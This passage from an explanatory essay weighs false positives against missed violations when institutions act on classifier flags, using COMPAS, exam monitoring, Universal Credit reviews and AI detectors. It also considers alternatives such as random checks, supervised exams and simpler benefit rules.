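Any threshold based on how bad each kind of error is depends on a value judgment that many people will reject. Most Americans don't share Blackstone's view. The University of Virginia School of Law reports that in national surveys of more than 12,000 people, over 60% considered false acquittals and false convictions equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse.

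The disagreement matters less for sanctions than it might seem. Ratios from five to one to twenty to one give thresholds between 83% and 95%, and weighting the two errors equally gives 50%. In the first example, 45% of the exam monitor's flags were correct, so punishing every flagged student would be wrong under all of these ratios. Only someone who thought missing a cheat was clearly worse than wrongly punishing a student could defend it.

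How bad a false positive is relative to a missed violation matters more for light checks, but an institution can't avoid choosing a ratio between the two. In the UK, 20% of the Universal Credit claims that officials reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. Reviewing them did more good than harm only if a needless review was less than a quarter as bad as a missed incorrect claim. Officials may believe that, and publishing the ratio would let claimants and taxpayers dispute it. A single ratio can still hide a conflict of interest, since the people harmed by false positives often don't benefit from catching violators.

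### Caps and rare violations

A strict cap on false-positive rates can make enforcement almost useless. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues' most accurate model had a false-positive rate of about 37% in its worst-treated group. When they capped the rate at 5% in every group, the overall error rate was 39%, not much better than the 44% from predicting that no one will reoffend.

A looser cap may not protect people enough when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million people break a rule, and a system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else, the most the cap allows. It flags 800 people correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so only 14% of its flags are right. For 91% of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%.

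If no system can meet a reasonable cap and still catch many violators, the available evidence isn't good enough to accuse people on that scale. The institution may still be able to use the score for brief checks, with a higher cap to reflect the smaller harm. It should also set a minimum detection rate, because a system that never flags anyone meets every cap. And it has to keep testing. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular published audits because AI models, detectors and the tools for evading them keep changing, according to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*

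### Enforcement without a classifier

The cost rule compares acting on a flag with doing nothing, but an institution may have a third option that makes flags unnecessary.

Random checks give everyone the same chance of being investigated. In the earlier fraud example, an agency used a model to choose 2,000 claims and found 1,200 incorrect ones. Because only 5% of all claims were incorrect, choosing 2,000 at random would find about 100 and subject 1,900 innocent people to an investigation, compared with 800 under the model. That is a serious drawback, although random checks would help any group whose innocent members the model selects more than 2% of the time. Random checks make more sense when the check is quick, when violations are common or when the model is barely better than chance.

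Universities can change the exam so that they don't have to identify who cheated. The supervised final at Brown couldn't prove who had cheated on the take-home midterm, but it gave the professor supervised work to grade. Supervised exams can't replace long research essays, and they may be harder for students who are disabled or live far away. Universities could keep the essay and talk briefly with each student about it, though this takes staff time and examiners may have biases of their own.

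Simpler benefit rules could prevent some violations. If American law let unmarried partners who live together claim tax credits for each other's children, some of the mistaken claims behind the racial gap in audits would become valid, and the IRS would have less reason to audit the people who make them. The government would pay out more in credits, but it would spend less on audits, and fewer eligible parents would lose their refunds because they missed a letter from the IRS.

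A platform could slow the spread of all new posts during a crisis, which would give its moderators more time without singling out any dialect. An AI company could withhold a dangerous capability from everyone except vetted users. Both measures avoid judging individual posts or requests, but they restrict people whom a good classifier would not have flagged.
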